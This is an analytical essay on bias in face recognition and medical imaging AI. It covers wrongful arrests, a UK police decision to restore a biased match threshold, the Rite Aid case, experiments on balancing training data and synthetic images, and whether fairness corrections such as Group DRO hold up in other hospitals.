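The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented US arrests tied to face recognition errors as of March 2026, mostly of Black people. In June, CBS News put the number at over a dozen in recent years. The figures are compatible because nine was a minimum, CBS reported three months later, and CBS included any wrongful arrest "linked to" the technology, which may be a looser test. A fair summary of both is at least a dozen arrests by mid-2026.

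The true number could be much higher. A case can be counted only if the defendant learns that police used the software, and many people accept a plea or see their charges dropped without finding out. There is even less evidence from Britain. According to police documents seen by Wilding and Boffey, forces hadn't reported any wrongful arrests from searches of the national database as of November 2025. By March 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had cited allegations of several in a letter to the Home Secretary, *Facial recognition technology* (2026). One concerned an Asian man whom police arrested for a burglary 100 miles away. The committee asked how the government tracks such arrests and how many there have been.

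We can't tell from these counts how often face recognition leads to a wrongful arrest, because nobody knows the total number of searches or arrests. New York police alone made 2,878 arrests that resulted from face recognition in their first five years of using it. The dozen or so wrongful arrests on the lists are a tiny share of such arrests nationwide, but the lists include only cases that came to light.

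Even when police publish their errors, the error rate depends on the choice of denominator. In a five-month trial of live recognition in Western Australia, cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces, produced nine incorrect alerts and led to 122 arrests, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), which summarises reports in the *Guardian*. That is about one incorrect alert for every 153,000 faces. But if each arrest came from one correct alert and there were no other alerts, about 7% of the alerts were wrong. The 7% figure is more relevant to an officer deciding whether to stop someone. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how police calculated the error rate.

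### The threshold that produced too few leads

Police can reduce false matches before anyone reviews them by raising the match threshold. In September 2024, Wilding and Boffey report, British police chiefs learned that the algorithm in the Police National Database was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. A month later it reversed the decision after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

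The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The council acknowledges in its documents that the change "significantly reduces the impact of bias" but says it badly damaged operational effectiveness. Forces complained that a tactic that used to work now "returned results of limited benefit".

Whether the forces had a good argument depends on how many of the lost matches were correct, and the published figures don't show this. Let q be the share of searches for someone who is in the database, t the share of those that return a match, and a the share of the other searches that return somebody by mistake. Then

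share of searches returning a match = q × t + (1 − q) × a

Based on these figures, the matches lost at the higher threshold could all have been wrong or all have been right. They were all wrong if 14% of the people searched for were in the database and the software found all of them at both thresholds. They were all right if 56% were in the database and the software never returned the wrong person, in which case the higher threshold made it miss three quarters of the suspects it could have found.

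On the National Physical Laboratory's clear photos, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of true matches, which suggests that many of the leads police lost were false. But CCTV images are worse, so true matches would also score lower, and police may have lost many real ones. A force could have checked how many were real by following up a sample of the lost matches. Without that evidence, a fall in leads is a poor reason to restore a setting known to be biased, since false matches count as leads too.

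Pete Fussey, who independently reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, said the episode raises the question of whether the technology is useful only if police accept its biases. The Home Office replied that it took the findings seriously and that the replacement algorithm had no statistically significant bias. It also said police would take no further action until trained officers had carefully reviewed the results.

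The public did not learn of the reversal for more than a year. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late 2025 and called it "disappointing" that nobody had told it earlier (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025). Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives for women than for men, and differences between racial groups, in the algorithm that police adopted in 2021. The same tests found seven times as many correct matches as with the previous algorithm, which helps explain why police wanted to keep the new one.

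Police could make the same decision again even with a better algorithm. The minister for policing told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the new algorithm "can be used" at settings with no statistically significant bias. The committee pointed out that the minister didn't say whether police must use those settings.

### What the police inspectors found

When the Home Office published the bias results in December 2025, it said police were confident that their training and procedures protected the public. It asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces in England and Wales, to investigate. The inspectorate reported in November 2026, and its findings undermine much of that confidence.

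Bot Mutiny reports that some investigators didn't know that a search result is intelligence, not evidence, or that they had to make further enquiries before acting on one. Some didn't do enough to corroborate a match. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on the results, which "led to inappropriate investigative action". The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some users had searched with pictures that were blurred or contained several faces.

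The inspectors' finding is the most direct evidence on whether human review protects the public, because they looked at real investigations. It shows that human review sometimes fails, but not how often. The phrase "a small number of cases" offers limited reassurance because police records may be incomplete. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch said police weren't logging their use of the technology, so people could become suspects without realising why. The Information Commissioner's Office had found related weaknesses when it audited five forces earlier in 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*, forces complied with the rules better for live recognition than for searches after a crime, and needed clearer records of where images came from and how they used them.

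CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face comparison software, cites the inspectorate's count of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026. It says 74% of them returned at least one possible match, which would be about 216,000. If officers mishandled only one in a thousand of these, that would be more than 200 investigations a year.

Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, said police remained committed to using it in an "ethical, proportionate and responsible" way. He welcomed the inspectors' recognition of its "exciting possibilities". In April 2025, *Police forces urged to 'fully exploit' facial recognition* (Cutler, 2025) reported that the inspectorate was encouraging forces to use it more. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promised new safeguards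 and an independent watchdog. A week later, the inspectorate's 2026 report said the law hadn't kept up with the technology.

### Rite Aid

Shop guards may have almost no time to review a match, because they have to decide what to do while the customer is still in the building. Rite Aid, a large American pharmacy chain, used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The Federation of American Scientists reports that staff confronted customers because of bad matches, made some of them leave, and searched an 11-year-old girl.

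In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, took action against Rite Aid, and the company may not use face recognition in its shops for five years. The regulators noted a higher false positive rate in shops that served mainly Black and Asian communities, and criticised Rite Aid for starting without proper safeguards. The company had also installed the system mainly in disproportionately non-white areas, used poor photos and trained its staff badly.

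The algorithm may well have been worse at recognising Black and Asian faces, but the higher false positive rate in those shops also depends on how many people on each shop's watchlist resembled its customers, as with NIST's gallery. A shop whose watchlist held five times as many people from its typical customer's group would have about five times as many false alarms with the same algorithm. To work out how much of the difference was due to the algorithm, a regulator would need each shop's watchlist as well as its alerts.

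Customers in the neighbourhoods where Rite Aid put its cameras bore most of the risk of a false accusation.

### Why one arrest can't prove dataset bias

It is also hard to tell whether biased training data caused a wrongful arrest. Most of the Americans in the documented cases are Black, and NIST's tests show that many algorithms produce more false matches for Black people, so the images used to train the algorithms may have contributed. But a picture as poor as the one of the hooded attacker in Gatlin's case could lead to a false match even if the training data were perfectly balanced. Whatever caused the match, Gatlin went to jail because police arrested him without other evidence.

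Police also scan some groups more than others. According to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026), ethnic minority people were 24% of those South Wales officers chose to scan with a face recognition phone app in 2025, but about 7% of the local population and 11% of people arrested. The figures cover only 271 scans, but the gap is too large to be chance. South Wales Police said the figures raised "concerns about disproportionality" and that it was reviewing its approach. Because officers scanned ethnic minority residents about four times as often per head as other residents, even an algorithm with identical error rates for everyone would falsely match them about four times as often.

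Who is in the gallery also matters when police search it after a crime, because the software can only return people whose photos are there. Liberty Investigates' *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* reports that British custody photos include many people who were never charged, and the inspectorate found that forces had kept images they should have deleted. If police arrest innocent people from one group more often, more of that group's innocent members are at risk of a false match.

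These factors multiply. Most false matches happen within a group, so

false matches in a group ≈ searches for that group × its members in the gallery × its false match rate

Police might search for members of group B twice as often as members of group A, and hold twice as many photos of them. If the groups are the same size, group B then suffers four times as many false matches, even if the algorithm's false match rate is the same for both. If that rate is also 10 times as high for group B, the group suffers 40 times as many.

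The algorithm's contribution can still be very large. If group B's false match rate is 10 times another group's, nine in ten of group B's false matches wouldn't have happened at the lower rate. But nobody can say whether a particular arrest resulted from one of these extra matches. The tenfold figure would also have to come from pictures like those police use, and most tests use much better ones. Even a reliable figure wouldn't show that the training data caused the difference.

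People from well-represented groups are wrongly arrested too. Police arrested a white grandmother from Tennessee while she was babysitting four children, over a bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She spent nearly six months in jail and lost her home because she couldn't pay her bills. White faces are common in most training data, so a shortage of them probably doesn't explain the mistake, although many algorithms produce more false matches for women than for men. Evidence of where she was at the time of the fraud could have protected her, whatever the software's error rate.

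## Whether adding data from missing groups fixes the errors

If a model makes more errors on a group that was rare in its training images, adding images of that group helps only if the shortage caused the errors. Researchers can test this by training the same model on different mixes of people and comparing the results for each group.

### Changing the share of women in chest X-rays

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained networks to detect 14 conditions in NIH chest X-rays. Women supplied 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images in each training set. The images of men and women included the same number of cases of each disease, so different disease rates couldn't explain the results. They used 20 random splits of the data and tested every network on men and women separately.

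Networks trained only on men had lower AUCs for women than networks trained only on women, and the reverse was true for men. When a quarter of the training images came from one sex, the average AUC for that sex was still significantly lower than when half did. The same pattern appeared in CheXpert and with two other network designs.

Training on equal numbers of images of men and women worked about as well for each sex as training on that sex alone. A developer could therefore replace half the images in an all-female training set with images of men without measurably reducing performance for women.

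The paper charts the drops in AUC and reports their statistical significance, but does not give their average size. Significance is a poor guide to size here, because even a small drop would be highly significant if it recurred in all 20 splits.

In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with training sets that were 0%, 50% and 100% women. They kept only one X-ray per patient, because some patients had dozens and one had 184. The mix strongly affected performance for some diseases. But in the NIH collection, networks detected pneumothorax better in men even when every training image came from a woman. In CheXpert, networks detected it better in women.

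The gaps probably come from something about the NIH images or their labels, which adding women to the training set wouldn't remove. When Weng and colleagues trained pneumothorax networks on one collection and tested them on the other, a large gap appeared only on NIH test images, whichever collection the training images came from. Another possible explanation is breast tissue, which hides part of the lungs and, as Ferrante and Echeveste note, makes women's X-rays harder for radiologists to read too. But that should have favoured men in both collections, and the gaps remained when Weng and colleagues removed the breasts by cropping out the lower two fifths of each image.

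Chest drains may be one reason the networks miss pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) more often in women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that networks in both collections were more likely to call patients free of pneumothorax if they had no drain. If fewer of the women with pneumothorax had drains, the networks would miss more of their cases. The developer would then need X-rays of untreated patients of both sexes.

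Balancing can also narrow one gap and widen another. AuntMinnieEurope's *Fairness-aware training improves pneumonia AI performance across sexes* describes a pneumonia model with an AUC of 0.882 for men and 0.837 for women. Its developers balanced the sexes in training and used a second method meant to reduce the model's reliance on sex. This reduced the overall performance gap, but the model's sensitivity improved more for men, so the gap in missed cases grew.

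### Removing a group or mislabelling it

In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared the effect of having too few people from a group with the effect of labelling them wrongly. In one experiment, they removed 20%, 80% or all of a disadvantaged group from the training data. In the other, they kept the whole group but relabelled 20%, 80% or all of its positive cases as negative. They left the test data unchanged in both.

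Five of the datasets held written records, such as income and credit data, and two held medical images. The table gives the percentage-point gap between groups in the share of positive cases found. The disadvantaged group was women in the NIH X-rays and dark-skinned people in Fitzpatrick17k, the collection of skin photographs.

| Change to the group's training data | Gap on X-rays | Gap on skin photographs |
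|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9 |
| 20% removed | 4 | 11 |
| 80% removed | 3 | 11 |
| All removed | 6 | 11 |
| 20% of positive cases mislabelled | 9 | 16 |
| 80% of positive cases mislabelled | 40 | 21 |
| All positive cases mislabelled | 48 | 28 |

Ceccon and colleagues found that mislabelling a fifth of the women's positive cases widened the gap more than removing every woman from the training data. They conclude that researchers overemphasise under-representation and that label bias matters more. This fits Jones and Glocker's finding that bad labels do the most harm when a group is easy to recognise, since a network could identify sex from these X-rays with an AUC of 0.998.

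The evidence against under-representation as a cause is weaker. Dark-skinned people supplied only 14% of the skin photographs, so the experiment compared a small share with an even smaller one. The gap was already 9 points before the researchers removed any photographs, and the experiment can't show whether adding thousands more would have closed it. On the X-rays, where women supplied 46% of the images, removing all the women's images widened the gap significantly. That agrees with Larrazabal and colleagues, although the effect was small compared with that of the labels.

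Ceccon and colleagues also suggest that if a fifth of a group's positive labels are wrong, it may be better to leave the group out of training. The results from the two image datasets give this weak support. Leaving out dark-skinned people narrowed the gap by 5 points, but with a standard deviation of 8, and leaving out women widened it by 3 points.

### When a group's share matters

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tried to predict which groups would benefit from a larger share of the training data. They retrained the final layer of networks already trained on a mixed sample, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points while keeping the total number of images fixed.

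In MIMIC-CXR, a chest X-ray dataset, the network detected fluid around the lungs in older patients equally well whether or not the retraining data included older patients. In HAM10000, a skin-image collection assembled from several sources, accuracy on images from one source was almost 10% lower when the retraining data included no images from that source.

Groups didn't reliably benefit more from added data when they had been rare in the original training data, when the network had done badly on them, or when they had an unusual balance of ill and healthy people, though all three are commonly assumed to predict the benefit. For example, patients with support devices made up less than 20% of the original data and gained nothing from a larger share.

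Alloula and colleagues propose that a group's share of the training data matters when the network's internal descriptions of that group's images differ from those of other groups. They measure this difference among people with the same diagnosis, using ε, the largest difference between two groups in the probability that a description falls in any given range. If ε is 0, the descriptions are distributed identically in both groups, and if it is 1, they don't overlap.

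Suppose the disease is equally common in both groups. Any final layer's accuracy for one group must then be within ε of its overall accuracy. If a developer trains two final layers on different mixes of people,

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

With ε = 0.02 and a 1-point change in overall accuracy, the group's accuracy can change by at most 5 points. This limit can fail when disease rates differ between groups. If the final layer finds more cases but raises more false alarms, its accuracy can rise for a group with a lot of disease while overall accuracy stays the same. A large ε only raises the limit, so it doesn't prove that the mix matters.

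In the experiments, though, a group's share tended to matter more when ε was larger. This also held when the researchers retrained whole networks or trained them from scratch, and the effects were up to ten times as strong. The effects in their main experiment were therefore small partly because they retrained so little of the network.

X-ray view and the source of an image usually separated groups more than sex or race did. When Alloula and colleagues adapted two large radiology models, balancing the data by view or procedure raised average accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect. A developer can estimate ε before paying for new images, but the estimate tends to be too high for small groups. A broad category such as "non-white" can also hide a smaller group whose images the network represents quite differently. The researchers warn against using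 their results to justify not collecting data from marginalised groups.

How much new images help a group also depends on how many it already has. Suppose each doubling of the group's images cuts its error rate by a fifth. Going from 100 images to 200 would lower an error rate of 40% to 32%. By 12,800 images the rate would be 8.4%, and another 100 would lower it by only about 0.02 percentage points. Most experiments on patient sex in X-rays use large collections in which both sexes are common, so they give little evidence about a group with a few dozen images.

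### Why equal numbers of faces can leave unequal errors

Balancing the training data did help in a controlled test of deepfake detectors, which tell AI-made videos of people's faces from real ones. *FairTalking-Bench* (2026) compared two training sets, each with 1,104 real and 1,104 fake videos, the same number of people and the same mix of video generators. One set was demographically balanced and the other was 65.3% male. Detectors trained on the balanced set were consistently more accurate and had smaller gaps between groups.

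This is good evidence that the mix of people can matter, but a deepfake detector doesn't have to tell one person from another. A face recognition network has to learn to tell people apart, so it needs photos of many different people, not just many photos. If group A supplies 100,000 photos of 10,000 people and group B supplies 100,000 photos of 1,000 people, the groups have equal numbers of photos, but the network has only a tenth as many people from group B to learn from.

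Some groups may also need more examples because their photos vary more, as with the hairstyles in FHIBE. Even when the Pew Research Center trained models on balanced data to tell women from men, the models did better on one sex.

False matches are especially hard to equalise, because they come from the few pairs of strangers with the highest scores. In the earlier bell-curve example, a one-point shift in group B's scores made false matches nearly 90 times as common. If better training data halved that shift, false matches in group B would still be about 10 times as common.

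Some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data can help but doesn't show what proportion of the training data should come from each group. The best mix might include more people from the group with more false matches.

### Filling gaps with synthetic images

A developer who can't get enough real images can generate synthetic ones, usually with a diffusion model. This kind of model learns to turn random noise into a picture that fits a description, such as a particular disease on dark skin. The developer then adds these to the real training images.

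Li, Zhang and colleagues (*FairGen*, 2026) tried this with skin photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans. They showed their image generator rare combinations of group and disease more often, and rewarded it for keeping different kinds of image distinct. Physicians then chose which of two images better matched a description such as "Age above 75, Demented", and the researchers trained the generator to favour the features of the chosen images.

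The table shows how disease classifiers performed on skin photographs. Both columns give gaps between skin-tone groups, so lower is better.

| Training images | Gap in how often the classifier predicts a disease | Gap in the share of cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 18.2 | 7.6 |
| With images from a standard generator | 25.0 | 8.2 |
| With images from FairGen | 4.5 | 2.7 |

Adding images from the standard generator, Stable Diffusion, widened both gaps, while FairGen narrowed them considerably. The results were less clear for chest X-rays, where the gap between men and women in cases found started at only 0.61. It fell to 0.43 with the standard generator and 0.49 with FairGen.

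The paper's summary reports a fairness improvement of 95.9% for skin images, but the gap in the share of cases found fell by 64%. The 95.9% figure matches the average of the percentage changes in four measures, one of which, a score for performance across groups, rose by about 203%.

A generator can also reproduce the shortage it is meant to fix. Of the researchers' 2,150 skin photographs covering five diseases, only 10.6%, or about 228, showed dark skin. Psoriasis often looks greyish or violet on dark skin and salmon pink on light skin. A generator that learned about psoriasis mainly from light skin could put pink patches on dark skin, and a classifier trained on those images would learn to look for the wrong colour. Similarly, if most of the real X-rays of collapsed lungs show a chest drain, the generated ones probably will too.

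The physicians should catch some of these mistakes when they make their choices. In a separate blind test, experts saw generated images beside real ones and chose which better matched the features of a disease. They chose the generated image in 85% of skin comparisons, 55% of chest X-ray comparisons and 25% of brain scan comparisons. The skin result is less reassuring than it looks because generated images may be more typical of a disease than real ones, and a classifier also has to recognise atypical cases.

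FairGen remained competitive on three outside collections but didn't come first on every fairness measure. Li and colleagues present it as a research tool that needs further testing before clinical use. Developers should test any classifier trained this way on real images, because a synthetic test set would contain the generator's mistakes.

### Cost and consent

Real images of a small group can be very expensive to collect. Measuring a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points takes about 139 ill patients, as calculated earlier. If a group makes up 1% of a hospital's patients and one in ten of its members has the disease, the hospital would have to scan about 139,000 people to find 139 ill patients from that group. If the group made up half the patients, about 2,780 scans would be enough. Working with hospitals that already serve the group is much cheaper than waiting for its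 members to appear in an ordinary collection, though a model could learn to rely on features of the new hospital's scanners instead of signs of disease.

Ceccon and colleagues recommend using scarce, carefully labelled images for testing before using them for training. This is sensible because without a good test set nobody can tell whether a fix has worked.

Many existing collections include people whom nobody asked for consent. Li and colleagues describe Fitzpatrick17k as a compilation of publicly available skin images with no single ethics approval. For MIMIC-CXR, ethics boards waived individual consent because the hospital had removed identifying details and the research didn't affect anyone's care.

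Removing names gives less protection to people in small groups, since age, sex and a rare diagnosis may be enough to identify one of a few dozen patients. It protects people in face photos even less, because their faces identify them. People can withdraw from some datasets, such as FHIBE, but deleting a photo doesn't change a model already trained on it.

People may also have good reasons to refuse to contribute data. A group that already suffers more false matches might not want to provide photos to improve police face recognition, even if the new system would make fewer mistakes about them.

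### Choosing a remedy by cause

Before paying for new images, a developer can train the model three times, using a quarter, half and then all of the group's existing images. If the group's miss rate falls from 30% to 24% to 19%, more images will probably help. If it stays near 30%, the developer should look for another cause. The test is less reliable for a group with very few images, because the miss rates will be imprecise and a quarter of the images may be too few for the model to learn anything.

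| Likely cause | Evidence for it | Remedy to try first | Effect of adding more of the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing people | Errors fall as the group's share of training images rises | Collect real images of the group, from varied people and places | Likely to help, with shrinking gains |
| Misleading cue | Errors follow the cue within every group | Collect the missing combinations, such as collapsed lungs without drains, or rebalance by the cue | Repeats the shortcut |
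| Wrong labels | Experts or biopsies disagree with the recorded answers more often for one group | Relabel the images, starting with the test set | Adds more wrong answers |
| Poor capture | The group's images are darker, blurrier or less detailed | Change the lighting, exposure, camera position or scanner settings | Can't restore detail that the camera didn't record |

When several causes are present, the developer should usually correct the test labels first, because wrong labels can make a useful repair look harmful. The developer should also improve the cameras or settings before collecting many more images, or they may pay for thousands with the same fault. Synthetic images are best kept for the first row of the table, and only when the real images already show how the disease looks in that group.

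## Whether training corrections still work in a new hospital

A developer who can't get more images of a group can change how the model learns from the existing images. Some of these corrections narrow the fairness gap on new patients from the same hospital. A hospital buying the model also needs to know whether the gap will stay narrow there, since its patients, scanners and disease rates may differ.

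### Three corrections

Ordinary training minimises a model's average loss, where the loss is the penalty for each prediction described in the two-hospital example. If L₁ is the average loss in group 1 and s₁ is that group's share of the training images, then

average loss = s₁L₁ + s₂L₂ + ...

A group that supplies 5% of the images therefore gets only 5% of the weight.

Reweighting makes every group count equally, whatever its size. With m groups, training minimises

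(L₁ + L₂ + ... + L_m) / m

A developer can do this by drawing training images from each group equally often.

Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the loss of the worst-off group:

max(L₁, L₂, ..., L_m)

The training program keeps a weight for each group and raises it when that group's loss is high. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and uses them to update the model. If another group's loss becomes the highest, that group's weight grows instead.

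The three goals can favour different models. In this invented example, group A supplies 95% of the images and group B 5%, and error rates stand in for losses.

| Model | Error in A | Error in B | Average | Average with equal weights | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 30% | 4.4% | 16.5% | 30% |
| 2 | 6% | 12% | 6.3% | 9.0% | 12% |
| 3 | 9% | 10% | 9.1% | 9.5% | 10% |

Ordinary training would favour model 1, reweighting model 2 and Group DRO model 3.

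Adversarial removal works on the model's internal description of each image. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict the patient's group from that description. The layers that produce the description learn to minimise

disease loss − λ × adversary's loss

Because of the minus sign, training favors descriptions from which the adversary predicts badly, and a larger λ removes more information about the group. ShorT makes the same adjustment when its λ is negative. A conditional version compares the groups separately among ill patients and healthy patients.

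All of these corrections need a group label for every training image, though not for the patients the finished model will see.

### Hair colour and sex in celebrity photographs

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested Group DRO by training networks to tell blond hair from dark hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men, so a network could use "man" as a shortcut for "dark hair". The researchers defined four groups, one for each combination of sex and hair colour.

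| Training method | Average accuracy | Accuracy in the worst-off group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 47.8% |
| Reweighting | 92.9% | 83.3% |
| Group DRO | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Both corrections greatly helped the worst-off group. Judging from the reported uncertainty, this group had only about 180 test images, so Group DRO's lead over reweighting could be due to chance.

A two-point drop in average accuracy affects many more people than the correction helps. In 100,000 photographs with the same mix as the training set, about 850 would show blond men. Group DRO would label about 350 more of these correctly than ordinary training would, but it would make about 2,350 more errors on everybody else. That may be worthwhile if errors on the rare group are much more harmful, for example if they are missed diseases and the extra errors on the other groups are false alarms.

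When Sagawa and colleagues trained networks in the usual way, accuracy on new images in the worst-off group was 41.1% with or without Group DRO. The networks had memorised the training images, so training loss was close to zero in every group and Group DRO had almost no difference between groups to correct. It helped only when the researchers prevented memorisation, either by stopping training early or by strongly penalising large weights in the network. With the penalty, accuracy in the worst-off group was 37.8% with ordinary training and 86.7% with Group DRO. Without test results for each group, a developer's statement that it used Group DRO is therefore weak evidence that its model is fair.

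### Moving chest X-ray models to other hospitals

The CelebA test used new photographs from the same collection. Yang, Zhang and colleagues asked whether corrections also work in other hospitals in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023). The final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2024 as *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*.

The researchers trained models on about 250,000 chest X-rays, 70% of the Boston collection MIMIC-CXR, and kept the rest for choosing and testing models. The four tasks were detecting fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart, or no disease at all. The researchers looked at gaps by age, sex, race, and sex and race combined. They used six training methods: ordinary training, reweighting, Group DRO, both versions of adversarial removal, and a general technique that averages a network's values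 over the course of training. They tried each method with 12 settings and repeated every run three times, which makes 4 × 4 × 6 × 12 × 3 = 3,456 models.

The corrections worked well on new images from Boston. Models trained the ordinary way missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. Group DRO and adversarial removal produced models that closed this gap and had a similar AUC.

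The researchers found much the same in photographs of the retina, where the miss rate for retinopathy, a disease of the retina, initially differed by 43 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 60 to 80. The initial gaps in skin images were under 2 points, so there was little to correct. They didn't test the eye and skin models on outside collections.

The chest X-ray models were tested on five outside collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a high AUC in Boston usually had a high AUC elsewhere, but a small fairness gap in Boston predicted a small gap elsewhere much less reliably. For detecting fluid around the lungs, the correlation between the gap across age groups in Boston and the same gap elsewhere was 0.98. For detecting collapsed lungs, with groups defined by sex and race combined, it was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be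 less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in 5 of the 16 pairs of task and attribute, and positive but below 0.5 in another 3.

Only one of the five collections, CheXpert, records race, so every outside result on race comes from Stanford. The researchers chose thresholds separately for each dataset. If they did this for the outside collections too, a hospital that kept the developer's threshold could see different gaps from those reported.

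One example shows how a gap can appear after a move. The researchers trained a model on CheXpert to recognise X-rays with no disease, then tested it in Boston. At Stanford, the rates at which it called ill women and ill men healthy differed by −0.1 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. In Boston the difference was 3.2 points, with women missed more often. The new gap is the old one plus the difference in how much each group's error rate changed:

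gap in Boston = gap at Stanford + (change for women − change for men)

The error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which accounts for the new gap, apart from rounding. A developer can therefore truthfully report no gap between the sexes and still sell a hospital a model that misses women more often than men there. The example doesn't show a correction failing, because this model had ordinary training.

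### What a smaller gap can cost

Closing a gap in error rates can make a model's scores harder to interpret. Among the "no finding" models, those with smaller fairness gaps tended to have larger gaps between groups in calibration, meaning how closely scores match actual rates. The correlation between the two gaps was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex and −0.64 for race. The fairer models also had worse F1 scores.

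This can happen when disease rates differ between groups. A correction may give ill patients the same spread of scores in both groups, and do the same for healthy patients. As in the glaucoma example, the same evidence means a higher chance of disease in the group where the disease is more common, so a doctor can't read a score as the same probability in both groups. A correction can sometimes equalize miss rates at one threshold without causing this problem, but one that reshapes all the scores can easily cause it.

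The trade-off matters more if doctors see the score and combine it with other evidence than if the program only sorts patients into "see now" and "see later" at a fixed threshold.

### Choosing a model before the move

A developer usually has to choose a model using only data from its own hospital. The researchers excluded models whose AUC in Boston was too far below that of the best ordinary model, then compared eight rules for choosing among the rest. For each rule, they measured how much larger the chosen model's fairness gap on outside data was than the smallest available, and averaged the difference over 42 combinations of collection, task and attribute.

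Gaps at other hospitals were smaller when the researchers chose the model whose internal descriptions held the least information about the patient's group, as measured by a probe's accuracy, than when they chose the model with the smallest gap in Boston. In a separate comparison of the models from each training method that were fairest in Boston, adversarial removal gave the smallest average gap at other hospitals.

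The direction of these results is more convincing than their reported certainty. The p-values go down to about 10⁻¹¹⁷, too small for a rank test on 42 values per method to produce. The researchers probably treated random resamples as separate observations, as the CheXzero study seems to have done. The 42 combinations also overlap heavily, because 16 use CheXpert and all draw on models trained in Boston. The main text doesn't give the average improvement, so a developer can't tell from it how much fairer the chosen model is likely to be.

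### Closing a gap by making a group worse off

Suppose a model misses 10% of ill patients in group A and 30% in group B. A correction could remove this fairness gap by bringing both rates to 10%, 20% or 30%. At 30%, group A is worse off and group B is no better off.

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) use "levelling down" to mean making a better-served group worse off without helping anyone else. They imagine a lung cancer program that finds fewer future cancers in Black patients than in white patients. A developer first moves some Black patients whose risk is uncertain from "low risk" to "high risk", which finds more cancers but also leads to more unnecessary scans. At some point the extra false alarms become unacceptable, and there may still be a gap between the groups. Many corrections would then close the gap by moving white patients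 whose risk is uncertain from "high risk" to "low risk", so that more of their cancers go untreated.

Training corrections can lower the better-served group's rate because the usual fairness measures require only that the groups' rates be equal, not that they be good. The most accurate way to make the rates equal is usually to change the least certain predictions in both groups, which raises one rate and lowers the other. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran two popular fairness toolkits on income and credit data, both narrowed gaps partly by lowering the better-served group's rate.

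A loss for the better-served group can sometimes help the other group. If a clinic can scan only 100 people a week, giving ten of group A's places to group B lowers detection in A and may raise it in B. The objection that the loss is pointless applies when the groups don't compete for limited places, as with software that can flag one patient without ignoring another.

In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested a range of existing corrections on image models, using CelebA with men and women as the groups. The corrections generally improved the standard fairness measures, but every one lowered accuracy for both sexes, including the sex for which the model was already less accurate.

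Their explanation resembles what Sagawa and colleagues saw with memorised images. When a network makes almost no errors on its training images, the gap on new images is approximately

|V_A − V_B|

where V is the error that comes from having learned from a limited sample. A correction that looks only at training images can't see this error, so it has no good way to reduce it in the worse-served group. But it can easily narrow the gap by damaging the network, because a program that guesses at random is equally bad for everyone.

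The two CelebA studies are compatible. Sagawa and colleagues prevented memorisation, chose models by their worst-group accuracy on held-back images, and treated blond men as a separate group. Zietlow and colleagues mostly compared all men with all women and didn't test Group DRO.

Zietlow and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they used the finer groups to test their own method, which adds synthetic faces for whichever group is doing worst. Accuracy in the worst-off group rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, while average accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. With only two groups and a smaller training set, the method raised accuracy in the worse-served group by a quarter of a point. But the gap between the two groups in the share of positive cases found grew from 23.2 to 25.0 points, so a buyer who looked only at that gap would have rejected the method despite the slight gain in accuracy.

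Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a model by its error rate in the worst-off group. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a minimum standard for every group, such as finding at least 85% of cancers, which better-served groups can exceed. Either is a better target than a small gap between groups, but someone still has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable.

The chest X-ray study doesn't show how much levelling down occurred in its models. The researchers report that AUC held up, even in the worst-off group. But miss rates can rise while AUC stays the same, as in the bell-curve example, so a buyer needs each group's miss rate before and after the correction.

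### Whether removing demographic information creates new bias

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (September 2026) argued in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* that developers shouldn't aim to erase demographic information from a model. If a model's internal descriptions have the same distribution in every group, the model must flag the same share of each group, which causes errors when disease rates differ between groups.

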